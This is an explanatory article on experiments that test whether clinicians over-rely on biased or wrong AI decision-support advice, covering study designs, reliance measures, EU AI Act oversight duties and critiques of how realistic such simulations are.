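# Biased Machine Advice and Clinical Decisions: What Simulated Experiments Can and Cannot Show About Real Clinics

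## How an experiment on biased machine advice works

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information or a recommendation about a patient, such as a suspicious area on a mammogram, a likely diagnosis, or a dose. Much of the newer software uses artificial intelligence (AI), and most of it leaves the clinician to confirm or dismiss its output. The clinician therefore has to notice when the software is wrong, as well as treat the patient.

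It is hard to test directly whether clinicians can do this, because nobody may slip deliberately biased advice into the care of real patients to see whether their doctors catch it. Lyell, Lustig and colleagues argue in *Using Clinical Simulation to Evaluate AI-Enabled Decision Support* that such effects matter for safety, but that testing them in real clinical studies would be neither feasible nor ethical. Researchers therefore build simulated tasks from invented or recorded cases, where no patient depends on the answer.

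The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of the AI systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a system's provider, usually the company that builds it, must supply it in a form that lets overseers understand its limits, override or disregard its output, and "remain aware" of their own tendency to rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) observe that this is the only psychological bias the Act names, and that to their knowledge no earlier EU law named a cognitive bias. They also see a mismatch, because the provider must make this awareness possible, but the hospital that uses the system chooses the overseers, and some causes of automation bias lie in how the hospital runs.

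These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed them until 2 December 2027 for listed sensitive uses, such as education and asylum, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, including medical devices. Late technical standards were one reason for the delay, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026.

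The regulatory route for medical devices may still change. LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) reported that in December 2025 the Commission proposed moving devices to the part of the Act's annex for products governed mainly by their own sectoral law, which would eventually adopt equivalent requirements. The May 2026 compromise kept devices under the high-risk rules, as MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) confirms, expressing some regret on behalf of the industry. But the revision of the device regulations themselves was still open in late November 2026, when Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) announced a parliamentary vote for December.

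### Biased advice and automation bias

Machine advice is biased when it is wrong in a systematic way for one kind of case or one group of patients. Two tools can both be 90% accurate even if only one of them is biased. One tool's errors may be spread across all kinds of patients and go in any direction. The other's may all occur in women with heart disease, because the developers trained it on records in which doctors had underdiagnosed heart disease in women.

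von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, describe how such a pattern can arise without anyone intending it. Suppose developers train a screening tool on data from a dengue outbreak, when dengue was more common than influenza or the common cold. Once the outbreak is over, the tool goes on diagnosing dengue too often and overlooks the two ordinary illnesses. Statisticians call this kind of skew in the training data class imbalance.

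When errors are scattered, there is no rule for deciding which recommendations to doubt. Systematic errors follow a pattern, so a clinician who knew it could discount the advice for the affected patients, while one who did not would repeatedly receive advice that was wrong in the same way. Von Felten and colleagues thought this repetition might make users suspicious of the tool, but also that users might gradually adopt its pattern as their own.

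Research on automation bias is much older than medical AI. Laux and Ruschemeier trace it to fields such as aviation and cite the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick among those who studied it early. Researchers distinguish errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong prompt, from errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine raised no alarm. In 2012 Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt published a systematic review of automation bias in a journal of medical informatics, and Lyell and others later studied it in electronic prescribing. The medical experiments took their basic method from the aviation researchers, who made the machine fail at a chosen moment and watched what the person did.

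### The parts of an experiment

Lyell and colleagues ran a small study that illustrates each part of this kind of experiment. They wanted to know whether medical students would rely too much on an AI that labels findings on chest X-rays.

Their participants were 34 students in the last two years of a medical degree at Macquarie University in Australia. The team studied students because beginners stand to gain most from help and may be least able to recognise bad help. Von Felten and colleagues instead recruited 46 laypeople through Prolific, an online recruitment site, because the public already consults symptom checkers. *Under what influence*, by Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, drew on four diagnostic studies in which 330 practitioners, from trainees to sub-specialists, made more than 15,000 decisions.

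Each student worked through nine cases, each with a short description of a patient and a chest X-ray. Seven X-rays had findings such as pneumonia, a collapsed lung or an inhaled object, and two were normal. A qualified radiologist validated the scenarios and the correct diagnoses beforehand. But in ordinary care, clinicians may learn the correct diagnosis weeks later or never. Laux and Ruschemeier think automation bias will be difficult to prove in legal disputes about oversight without a known true outcome.

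The researchers wrote the advice themselves and presented it as the output of an AI. Experimenters call this the Wizard of Oz method, and advice of this kind is called synthetic AI. The students were debriefed afterwards. Von Felten and colleagues instead trained two real models on synthetic patient data, one on data with the three diseases in balance and one on data with too many dengue cases. Experimenters control every error when they write the advice by hand. They lose some of that control when they train a model, but the errors then have the pattern that skewed data actually produce.

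The schedule determines how often the advice is wrong and on which cases. Every student saw three cases with correct advice, three with incorrect advice and three with none, with cases assigned to these conditions at random. Half of the advice was therefore wrong, although the instructions said the tool had "occasionally been incorrect" and told students always to double-check it. Experimenters use such schedules mostly to limit the number of cases, since a participant would have to read about 60 assisted cases to meet three errors from a tool that errs 5% of the time. The wrong advice in this study consisted of plausible false findings that varied from case to case, so it was incorrect but not biased in the strict sense. The dengue-heavy model of von Felten and colleagues, by contrast, was biased by construction. Experimenters often study incorrect and biased advice under the same heading,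 but a result about one need not hold for the other.

The response format determines what participants can answer and when. The students gave a provisional diagnosis after reading the description and a final one after seeing the X-ray and the advice together, so either the X-ray or the advice could have changed their minds. Von Felten and colleagues kept the evidence the same between the two answers. Their participants read a list of symptoms, chose between common cold, influenza and dengue, saw the advice, and chose again. In this forced-choice format, participants must pick one of the listed answers and cannot order a blood test, ask a colleague or wait a day.

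An experiment also needs to compare decisions made with advice to decisions made without it. The X-ray study made this comparison within each student. For three of the nine cases, the screen showed a message that no decision support was available. Other experimenters put people into separate groups, one with advice and one without. This takes more participants, but it prevents habits picked up in one condition from affecting decisions in the other.

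The last element is the outcome measure, which here was the share of correct final diagnoses. The students were right 60% of the time without advice, 81% with correct advice, and 49% with incorrect advice. Each percentage is based on about 102 diagnoses (34 students, three cases each), so the drop of 11 percentage points represents roughly eleven diagnoses. The paper gives no confidence intervals, and some of the drop could be due to chance.

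### Measuring reliance

With incorrect advice, 51% of diagnoses were wrong, but so were 40% of diagnoses made with no advice. Some students would have missed the pneumonia on their own, so not all of the 51% reflects over-reliance. To separate the machine's influence from ordinary error, researchers need to know what each person thought before the advice appeared.

If the person's first judgement and the advice disagree, and one of them is correct, there are four possible outcomes. Von Felten and colleagues take this four-outcome scheme from earlier work by Max Schemmer and colleagues.

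| First judgement | Advice | What the person does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Wrong | Keeps the first judgement | Correct self-reliance |
| Correct | Wrong | Changes to follow the advice | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Correct | Changes to follow the advice | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Correct | Keeps the first judgement | Incorrect self-reliance |

Two ratios summarise the counts. Relative self-reliance is the count of correct self-reliance divided by the combined count of correct self-reliance and over-reliance. Relative AI reliance is the count of correct AI reliance divided by the combined count of correct AI reliance and incorrect self-reliance. A person who always followed good advice and resisted bad advice would score 1 on both. Both ratios are needed because someone who ignored the machine altogether would score 1 on the first and 0 on the second.

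When a participant's first judgement already agrees with the advice, the final choice cannot show whether the advice had any influence. A participant who answers "influenza", sees the machine propose influenza and stays with that answer might have done the same without the advice. The advice may have made that person more confident, but the choice alone would not show this.

Many experimenters nonetheless report over-reliance more simply, as the share of wrong recommendations that participants end up accepting, and the two measures can differ widely. For example, in a task with two possible answers and 100 wrong recommendations, participants might have already made the same mistake in 30 cases and keep their answer. In the other 70, they might start with the correct answer but switch in 14. The simple count gives 44 acceptances out of 100, or 44%. Counting only the cases where the advice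 could have changed a correct answer gives 14 out of 70, or 20%. Campagner and colleagues object to using agreement alone as a measure for a related reason. In their four studies, agreement between clinicians and AI reached 81%, while the machine's influence on the quality of decisions varied widely between studies.

Asking for a first judgement doesn't fully solve the problem either. After registering their plan, Von Felten and colleagues realised that repeated contact with the AI might change even the answers people gave before seeing its advice on the next case, so they added trial order to the analysis to track this. They concluded that class imbalance disrupted people's sense of when to rely on the tool and reinforced base rate neglect, the habit of giving too little weight to how common a disease is. The study covered 46 lay participants and three diseases, so this is early evidence,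 but it suggests that a first judgement made late in an experiment may no longer be independent of the machine.

For doses, risks and other quantities, where people can move part of the way, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose a doctor first chooses a dose of 0.10, the machine recommends 0.30, and the doctor settles on 0.15. The doctor has moved 0.05 out of a possible 0.20, so the weight given to the advice is 0.25. The weight is 0 if the doctor ignores the advice and 1 if the doctor adopts it. Campagner and colleagues list the same ratio with absolute values in the numerator and denominator, which removes the direction of the change. A doctor who reacts against the advice and drops to 0.05 scores −0.25 on the signed version but +0.25 on the absolute one. When the advice equals the first estimate, the denominator is zero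 and the ratio is undefined, so prior agreement is a problem for this measure too.

The weight measures how far a doctor moves toward the machine's dose, so a reader needs the correct dose to judge whether the move did harm. The same mean weight can also arise in very different situations for patients. A mean of 0.25 could come from every doctor moving a quarter of the way to the machine's dose, or from one doctor in four adopting it outright while the other three ignore it.

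### From online vignette to working clinic

An experiment has internal validity to the degree that its design lets researchers attribute a difference in outcome solely to what they varied, which here is the advice. Randomly allocating cases, as the X-ray study did, helps with this. External validity is the degree to which the result holds for other people, settings, outcomes and versions of the treatment. Design choices that improve one often weaken the other. In *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021) surveyed more than 100 papers and found tasks as remote from practice as prescribing medicine to aliens. They write that such tasks suit lay participants and keep out confounding factors, but that the results may not carry over to real applications.

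Medical experiments vary in realism. The least realistic is the online vignette, a few lines about a fictitious patient and a list of answers, which anyone can complete at home. The X-ray study was a little more realistic. It also ran on a web platform, but the students read the images in medical viewer software and were told to treat each scenario as a real patient. Simulation suites are more realistic still. There, a clinical team might work through an emergency such as a massive blood transfusion with decision support available. The most realistic is the field study, in which researchers observe clinicians making decisions about real patients in ordinary care.

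Lyell and colleagues use a chain of five stages, adapted from the informatics researcher Enrico Coiera, to show which effects each kind of study can measure. A clinician consults the tool, receives information from it, makes a decision, and may change the treatment as a result, after which the patient may do better or worse. A simulation can measure the decision and the intended treatment. It has no real patient whose outcome can be measured, so researchers compare the decision with a guideline or an expert's answer instead. A field study includes real patients, as well as colleagues, interruptions and the chance to order another test. But researchers no longer control when the machine is wrong, and for many patients they cannot be certain that it was.

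## The view that the experiments warn of a real danger

One view is that hospitals should take these simulated experiments as a warning. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) read their own results this way in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, where they write of the "practical danger" of using biased models in health care.

On this view, clinicians who make good decisions on their own make worse ones when they receive biased advice, and experience usually reduces the effect without removing it. Researchers have also found people following wrong advice in tasks as different as reading mammograms and diagnosing ear infections, so the effect is probably not peculiar to one task. If the view is right, a clinician's supervision does not by itself protect the patients a tool is biased against, and laws that require human oversight will protect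 patients less than legislators expect.

### Advice biased against groups of patients

Adam and colleagues recruited 438 clinicians by emailing staff and residents at hospitals in the United States and Canada, and 516 non-experts through social media and university mailing lists. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or call the police. Participants were told to call the police only if the man might turn violent. Sending medical help to a violent man could endanger first responders, while calling the police unnecessarily could endanger the patient.

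The researchers assigned the men's race and religion at random, so the same emergency involved a white man for one participant and an African-American man for another. If participants called the police more often for African-American men, differences between the emergencies could not be the reason.

To produce biased advice, the team further trained GPT-2, an early language model, on 2,000 short example sentences. The resulting model suggested calling the police much more often when the man was African-American or Muslim, while an unbiased model suggested it equally often whatever the man's race or religion. The advice came in two styles. Prescriptive advice recommended calling for either police or medical help. Descriptive advice only flagged a call for risk of violence, or showed no flag. Four groups of participants each received one combination of model and style, and a fifth group, the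 baseline, decided without advice.

The table gives the results for clinicians, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference.

| Group | Clinicians | Odds ratio for calling the police: African-American against white men | Odds ratio for calling the police: Muslim men against men whose religion the summary did not mention | Odds ratio for calling the police when the AI suggested it |
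|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no advice | 102 | 0.84 (0.60–1.17) | 0.85 (0.60–1.20) | – |
| Prescriptive, unbiased | 87 | 0.72 (0.50–1.04) | 0.98 (0.67–1.44) | 2.74 (1.76–4.25) |
| Prescriptive, biased | 90 | 1.54 (1.06–2.25) | 1.49 (1.01–2.21) | 2.82 (1.81–4.40) |
| Descriptive, unbiased | 80 | 0.99 (0.69–1.41) | 1.01 (0.70–1.47) | 1.57 (1.04–2.38) |
| Descriptive, biased | 79 | 1.12 (0.76–1.65) | 0.79 (0.53–1.18) | 0.87 (0.57–1.33) |

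Clinicians without advice showed no significant difference by race or religion in how often they called the police, but those who received biased prescriptive advice called more often for African-American and Muslim men. If a clinician called the police for 30% of white men, an odds ratio of 1.54 would mean calling for about 40% of African-American men in the same situations. Non-experts responded similarly, with odds ratios of 1.55 for African-American men and 1.72 for Muslim men.

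Adam and colleagues could not rule out that their participants were biased to begin with. The summaries stated race and religion outright, for example by explaining that a man had not been drinking because he was a practising Muslim, and a name, an accent or a photograph might have aroused prejudices that a plain statement did not. This weakens the claim that biased software led unbiased people to make biased decisions. It is less of a problem for the claim that the software made their decisions more unequal, because every group read race and religion in the same form. The odds ratio for African-American men under biased prescriptive advice is about 1.8 times the one at baseline, and the published intervals imply a 95% range of roughly 1.1 to 3.0. For Muslim men the figure is about 1.75, with a range that starts just above 1. The effect is therefore probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

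Some features of the study make the result harder to dismiss. The team excluded anyone who finished in under five minutes, which removed the most careless respondents. The findings also held when the team adjusted for respondents' race, gender and attitudes to policing. But few clinicians decide whether to send the police to a caller. Adam and colleagues concede that the decision is not strictly medical, but compare it to choices hospital staff face with a patient who may be violent, such as whether to use restraints or call armed guards. They also do not explain in the main text of their article what they told participants about the models' bias.

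Sarah Jabbour, Michael Sjoding, Jenna Wiens and colleagues found a similar result with a more conventional medical task, in a study published in the medical journal *JAMA* in December 2023. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the team tested 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants on written cases of acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs cannot get enough oxygen into the blood. The participants worked in 13 US states, according to PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024). They had to decide whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, several of these or none.

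According to Live Science's *Biased AI can make doctors' diagnoses less accurate*, each clinician diagnosed two patients alone, six with AI predictions and one with help from a hypothetical colleague who was always right. Three of the six AI predictions came from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. For example, one such model overestimated the likelihood of pneumonia in patients over 80, and another overestimated the likelihood of heart failure in patients with obesity.

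Working alone, clinicians were right about 73% of the time, compared with 75.9% with the standard model and 61.7% with a biased one. They chose the correct treatment in 70.3% of cases alone and in 55.1% with biased predictions.

Half of the participants also saw a heatmap showing which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced the AI's prediction. With the standard model, heatmaps raised accuracy from 75.9% to 77.5%. With a biased model, the heatmap could reveal the bias, for example by highlighting low bone density, which is common in patients over 80 but has nothing to do with pneumonia. Even so, clinicians who saw heatmaps were only slightly more accurate with biased predictions than those who did not. One reason may be that many participants were not looking for bias. Nearly 67% did not know that an AI model could be systematically biased, according to Healthcare Dive.

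The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, almost four times the 2.9 points by which the standard model raised it. If those figures held in a hospital, a tool could give biased predictions for up to about one patient in five before average accuracy fell below what clinicians achieved alone. A hospital that monitored only the average could therefore record an improvement while its patients over 80 received worse diagnoses than before.

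### Advice that is wrong without being biased

Most other experiments in this field use scattered errors, which test only whether clinicians catch a machine's individual mistakes.

In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) showed 259 Swedish primary care physicians and medical students 21 photographs of eardrums, for 30 seconds each. Participants first chose, without advice, between a normal eardrum, fluid behind the eardrum and an acute infection. They then saw the photographs again in a new order, with probabilities from a fictitious AI that favoured the wrong diagnosis for three of the 21.

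Overall, accuracy rose from 64% to 75% with the AI's help, but on the three photographs with wrong advice it fell from 41% to 25%. When the AI contradicted them, participants were about as likely to give way whether it was right or wrong. According to the published counts, they abandoned 174 of their 322 correct answers (54%) on those three photographs after seeing the wrong advice. When their first answer was wrong and the advice was right, they switched to the correct answer in 784 of 1,530 cases (51%).

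Some people would have changed their answers on a second look anyway, but this probably explains little of the 54%, because participants abandoned a correct first answer only 9% of the time when the advice agreed with it. Hedman and colleagues acknowledge that the three photographs were harder than the rest even without advice. People may give up a correct answer more easily when they are unsure of it, so wrong advice might have done less harm on easier cases.

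An AI tool can also mislead clinicians by failing to flag disease. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a 2026 eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 mammography examinations with and without AI prompts. In the cases that the AI missed, the readers detected a median of 71% of cancers alone and 39% with the AI. Sánchez treats the result only as a signal, because the sample was small and the researchers had chosen a set of examinations with an unusually high share of errors. The result matters to the wider argument because a biased tool may do much of its damage by missing disease, such as heart disease in women.

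Dratsch, Chen and colleagues found larger falls in accuracy in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, published in *Radiology*. They asked 27 radiologists to assign each of 50 mammograms a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast imaging findings, with suggestions from what they presented as an AI system. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but wrong for 12 of the next 40. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was correct and for 19.8% when it was wrong.

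That 60-point gap overstates the harm from wrong advice because it also includes the benefit of correct advice. For example, if a radiologist were right 60% of the time alone, 80% with a correct suggestion and 20% with a wrong one, the wrong suggestion would account for 40 of the 60 points. The study can't show how much of the actual gap is harm and how much is benefit because the team did not compare the results with readings done without AI, a limitation they acknowledged, according to Diagnostic Imaging.

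*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, *NEJM AI*, 2026), a randomised trial in Pakistan, has the same limitation. The team gave 44 physicians 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. The physicians could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual resources. The control group received the recommendations unaltered, while the treatment group received versions with deliberate errors in three of the six.

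Under the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), physicians earned points for plausible diagnoses, the findings that supported or opposed each one, and sensible next steps. Three assessors graded the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. The control group averaged 84.9% and the treatment group 73.3%, and the difference after adjustment was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Half of the treatment group's cases contained no planted error, so the difference on the flawed cases alone was probably larger.

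The Pakistani trial answers an objection that the other experiments gave people advice they had not requested. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) had suggested that doctors might rely on AI less if they received its advice only on request. Participants in the trial could choose whether to consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. The errors still lowered the treatment group's scores. However, the trial had no group that received the advice automatically, so voluntary use may have reduced the harm without preventing it.

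Gaube and colleagues had studied whether it matters that the advice comes from a machine. They showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with a short case description and written advice. Human experts had written the advice, but half of the participants believed it came from an AI and the other half believed it came from an experienced radiologist. The advice was wrong in two of the eight cases. Radiologists rated the same advice lower in quality when it was labeled as coming from an AI, but the label did not significantly affect the accuracy of their diagnoses. Both the radiologists and the other physicians did much worse with wrong advice than with correct advice, whatever its supposed source.

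Even if doctors follow a colleague's bad advice as readily as a machine's, the machine can pose a new danger. Different colleagues make different mistakes, but a hospital may install one tool for everyone, and a bias in that tool then reaches each doctor who uses it. The study also shows why surveys of trust are a poor substitute for experiments. Radiologists who said they thought less of the AI's advice were no better at resisting it.

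These studies of plain error are also relevant to bias because, to a clinician with a single patient, a biased recommendation looks like any other wrong recommendation. A clinician treating an 82-year-old with heart failure and a falsely high pneumonia score faces the same problem whether the model makes that mistake once or with every patient over 80. Evidence that clinicians often accept individual errors is therefore evidence that they would often accept individual biased recommendations. If a tool makes most of its errors on one group of patients, that group will bear most of the resulting harm.

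The argument is weaker for repeated use, because over several months a clinician might notice that a tool keeps diagnosing pneumonia in very old patients. Experiments with scattered errors cannot show whether people would learn such a pattern. The studies by Adam and Jabbour do use patterned errors, but participants had little chance to discover the pattern because they saw only eight calls in Adam's study and three biased predictions each in Jabbour's. Both studies support the claim that biased advice harms decisions when people first use a tool. Only Adam and colleagues directly measured whether clinicians came to treat patient groups differently, so the claim that biased advice makes clinicians' decisions discriminatory depends mainly on one experiment.

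### How much expertise protects

A common reassurance is that inexperienced people may follow a faulty machine but experienced clinicians will overrule it. Several of the experiments allow a comparison, and the table shows accuracy with wrong advice beside the best comparison each study offers.

| Study | Group | Comparison | Accuracy in the comparison | Accuracy with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
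| Dratsch and colleagues, mammograms | Inexperienced radiologists | Correct advice | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| | Moderately experienced | Correct advice | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| | Very experienced | Correct advice | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Hedman and colleagues, eardrums | Medical students | Same images, no advice | 35% | 17% |
| | Physicians, up to 5 years | Same images, no advice | 40% | 24% |
| | Physicians, 6–10 years | Same images, no advice | 42% | 27% |
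| | Physicians, 11 years or more | Same images, no advice | 56% | 36% |

The very experienced radiologists averaged more than 15 years of practice, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). They resisted wrong suggestions better than their juniors did, but still chose the correct category only 45.5% of the time when the system was wrong. That figure is rough because the group had only five radiologists, against 11 in each of the other two. The inexperienced readers were especially likely to follow the system when it suggested too high a category, an error that can lead to unnecessary further tests.

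Hedman and colleagues write that incorrect suggestions did not mislead the most experienced physicians in their study, but this group's accuracy on the three photographs fell by 20 percentage points, slightly more than any other group's. The conclusion seems to rest on a measure they call automation bias, which was 0.9 for the most experienced physicians and 1.2 overall. The overall value matches the number of correct answers that participants abandoned after wrong advice (174) divided by the number they kept (148). If the measure is this ratio, the most experienced physicians abandoned just under half of their correct answers. Their final accuracy was the highest mainly because they had been the most accurate before the advice.

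Gaube and colleagues also found wide variation within each specialty. About 42% of the internal and emergency physicians answered incorrectly in both cases where they received wrong advice, compared with 28% of the radiologists. Another 17% of the internal and emergency physicians and 28% of the radiologists got both right. Some of the failures would have happened without any advice. But nothing the team measured about the doctors, including years of experience, significantly predicted who would be susceptible, so a hospital could not easily identify the staff most at risk.

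The best evidence that expertise protects against bad AI advice comes from *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study at Ankara University by Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026). Twenty radiology residents read 15 synthetic breast imaging reports, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. Each report had two versions, one with a reasonable estimate and one with a badly wrong estimate, and each resident saw only one version. The ten early-stage residents recommended the right management in 77.3% of cases with a reasonable estimate and 45.3% with a wrong one. For malignant cases, their accuracy fell from 92% to 48%. The ten advanced residents, who had all completed a rotation in breast radiology, did almost as well with wrong estimates (89.3%) as with reasonable ones (90.7%).

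Differences in the task may explain much of why these residents withstood wrong advice when radiologists with 15 years' experience did not. The residents read a written report that already described the findings, and the wrong estimates were 33 to 80 percentage points away from the reasonable ones. Someone who knew what the findings meant could see that the number did not fit. When the AI was wrong, the advanced residents' median confidence in it fell from 5 to 1 on a five-point scale. The radiologists in the mammography experiment had to interpret the images themselves, and a plausible suggestion can change what a reader thinks an image shows. Expertise probably protects best against errors that are large and easy to check. A bias that slightly raises the estimated risk for one group of patients would be harder to spot, although none of these studies tested one that small.

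Sjoding told Live Science that there was still optimism that more specific training would help clinicians use AI models effectively. But all 44 physicians in the Pakistani trial had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically, and the planted errors still lowered their scores. The trial had no untrained group, as Sánchez points out, so the course may still have made the physicians more resistant to the errors.

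The most direct evidence on biased advice in particular is the comparison of clinicians and non-experts by Adam and colleagues. The two groups' odds ratios for African-American men were almost identical. But clinical training does not teach people how to triage calls to a crisis hotline, so this result is weaker evidence of how a cardiologist would respond to biased advice about a patient's heart.

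### Prescriptive and descriptive advice

The hotline experiment also produced the most hopeful result in this research. When the biased model only flagged calls for risk of violence, clinicians showed no significant racial or religious disparity. The flag carried the same information as the recommendation, since the model raised it in exactly the cases where it would have suggested calling the police, but participants still had to decide what to do.

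There is strong evidence that flags reduce the AI's influence. With biased prescriptive recommendations, clinicians' odds of calling the police were 2.82 times as high when the AI suggested it. With biased flags the ratio was 0.87, which is compatible with no influence. The evidence that flags also remove the disparity is weaker. For African-American men the odds ratios were 1.54 with recommendations and 1.12 with flags, and their confidence intervals overlap so much that chance could explain the difference. For Muslim men the difference was larger, with ratios of 1.49 and 0.79.

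Ignoring a flag is useful only when the flag is wrong. Clinicians followed the unbiased model's flags to some extent (odds ratio 1.57), which would be ideal if it meant they could tell good flags from bad ones. Adam and colleagues suggest more modestly that clinicians may have stopped paying attention to the biased model because it recommended calling the police more often overall, which they may have found unreasonable. A biased tool that raised no more alarms than an unbiased one, but for the wrong people, might not make clinicians as suspicious.

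The timing of the advice matters too. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that physicians deferred more to an AI's suggestion when they saw it before forming their own judgement. The researchers had expected this less of experienced clinicians than of laypeople. A hospital could respond by having doctors record a diagnosis before the software shows its own.

Another option is to warn clinicians about particular recommendations. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors in three of six cases. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a traffic light. The researchers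 produced these case ratings by averaging those of three other language models. The group with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

That is a substantial gain, but the trial used errors planted by a researcher, which other language models have a good chance of detecting. They would be less likely to detect a bias they had learned from the same kind of medical records, and the traffic light could then show green for a biased recommendation.

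## The view that the experiments produce the over-reliance they report

Critics of these experiments argue that the tasks encourage people to follow the advice. In a typical study, participants read one short case after another on a screen, and checking each recommendation takes effort and earns them little. Each case also contains so few facts that the advice may be the best evidence they have. Accepting it can therefore be a sensible way to get through the session. Doctors who accepted the advice in an online study might still question a strange recommendation about a real patient.

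If the critics are right, over-reliance should fall when researchers shorten the series of cases, add information about the patient or attach consequences to errors. Researchers have tried all three changes, and none has reliably reduced over-reliance. The critics' best evidence is a realistic simulation of intensive care in which physicians rejected most of the dangerous advice they received.

### Three mismatches with clinical work

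Turchi, Mikhaylova and colleagues (2025) came to this view after running their own experiment, which they describe in *Ecological Validity Missing in AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Research*. Ecological validity is how closely a study's conditions resemble the setting it is meant to represent. The team had planned to compare two interfaces for DoctOral-AI, a prototype that classifies photographs of mouth lesions as cancer, ulcers or injuries. Ten dental specialists diagnosed lesions from photographs, first alone and then with the AI's classification. In interviews, the specialists explained how little this resembled their work, and the team decided these comments were the study's most useful result.

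The experiment presented cases in an unbroken sequence and asked for an immediate decision on each, whereas clinical decisions develop over time, as a dentist observes the patient, consults colleagues and reconsiders. The specialists also said that in practice they would consult such a tool only occasionally, mainly for complex or ambiguous lesions.

The photographs also left out information about the patient. "We don't actually work this way," one senior clinician told the researchers, and listed braces, smoking and age as things that could change the diagnosis.

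Finally, the experiment scored diagnoses mainly by whether they were correct, while the specialists also cared about how sure they were and how serious a mistake would be. For example, a dentist might send a doubtful sore for biopsy because missing a cancer would be far worse than an unnecessary test. If the sore turned out to be harmless, that decision would be an error under a simple accuracy score.

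*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) runs into the same difficulty with scoring. It judges physicians' treatment plans by estimated mortality and by an expert panel's ratings, and describes both as imperfect substitutes for whether the patient would have survived. But crude scores can hide harm as well as exaggerate it. They are less of a problem in the simplest experiments on wrong advice, because a physician who gives up a correct diagnosis for a false one has been misled, even if accuracy is not all that matters in medicine.

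The three mismatches are plausible, but the evidence for them is comments from ten people. Turchi and colleagues did not compare a rushed version of the task with a slower one, or photographs alone with photographs plus a medical history, so they could not show that any mismatch causes over-reliance. Their participants also did not rely heavily on the AI. The average weight of advice was 0.10 with one interface and 0.14 with the other, on a scale where 1 means adopting the advice completely. The higher figure came from the interface that revealed information in stages, which the team had designed to reduce reliance on the AI.

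### Long series and complacency

Complacency is a gradual loss of vigilance in someone who supervises a machine that usually works. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2023) suspected that experimenters were causing it by giving participants too many tasks. In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, they list earlier experiments in which each person completed 20 to 50 tasks, and describe their own experiment to test whether the number of tasks mattered.

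The researchers recruited 47 people through university mailing lists and a survey website. Each participant read 50 short biographies and chose each person's occupation from five options, with a statistical model's prediction displayed above the text. The researchers divided the biographies into ten blocks of five and put exactly one wrong prediction in each block, so they could measure over-reliance at ten points in the series. They measured it as the share of participants who agreed with the wrong prediction.

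Some participants did all 50 tasks in one session. Others did one block at a time, with a break of at least an hour before the next. In both groups, some participants also saw coloured highlights on the words that had influenced the prediction.

In the team's regression, over-reliance rose by about 1.5 percentage points per block, or roughly 13 points from the first block to the last. Participants also sped up, with the fitted time per biography in the single session falling from about 24 seconds to about 10. One would expect both changes if participants were growing complacent.

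But splitting the series into short sessions made no clear difference. Over-reliance also rose among people who had short sessions and saw the highlights. It fell slightly among those who had short sessions without highlights, but each of the four groups had only about a dozen people, so this could easily be noise. The short-session participants accepted more wrong predictions overall, but the difference was not significant when the team compared each person's total.

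Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations. The short sessions may not have made the work less tiring, since participants complained about having so many of them. Alternatively, people may come to trust an AI more as they use it, however researchers space out the tasks. In that case, the increase would reflect a real problem with AI advice that could also appear in a hospital. They concluded that the cause was unclear.

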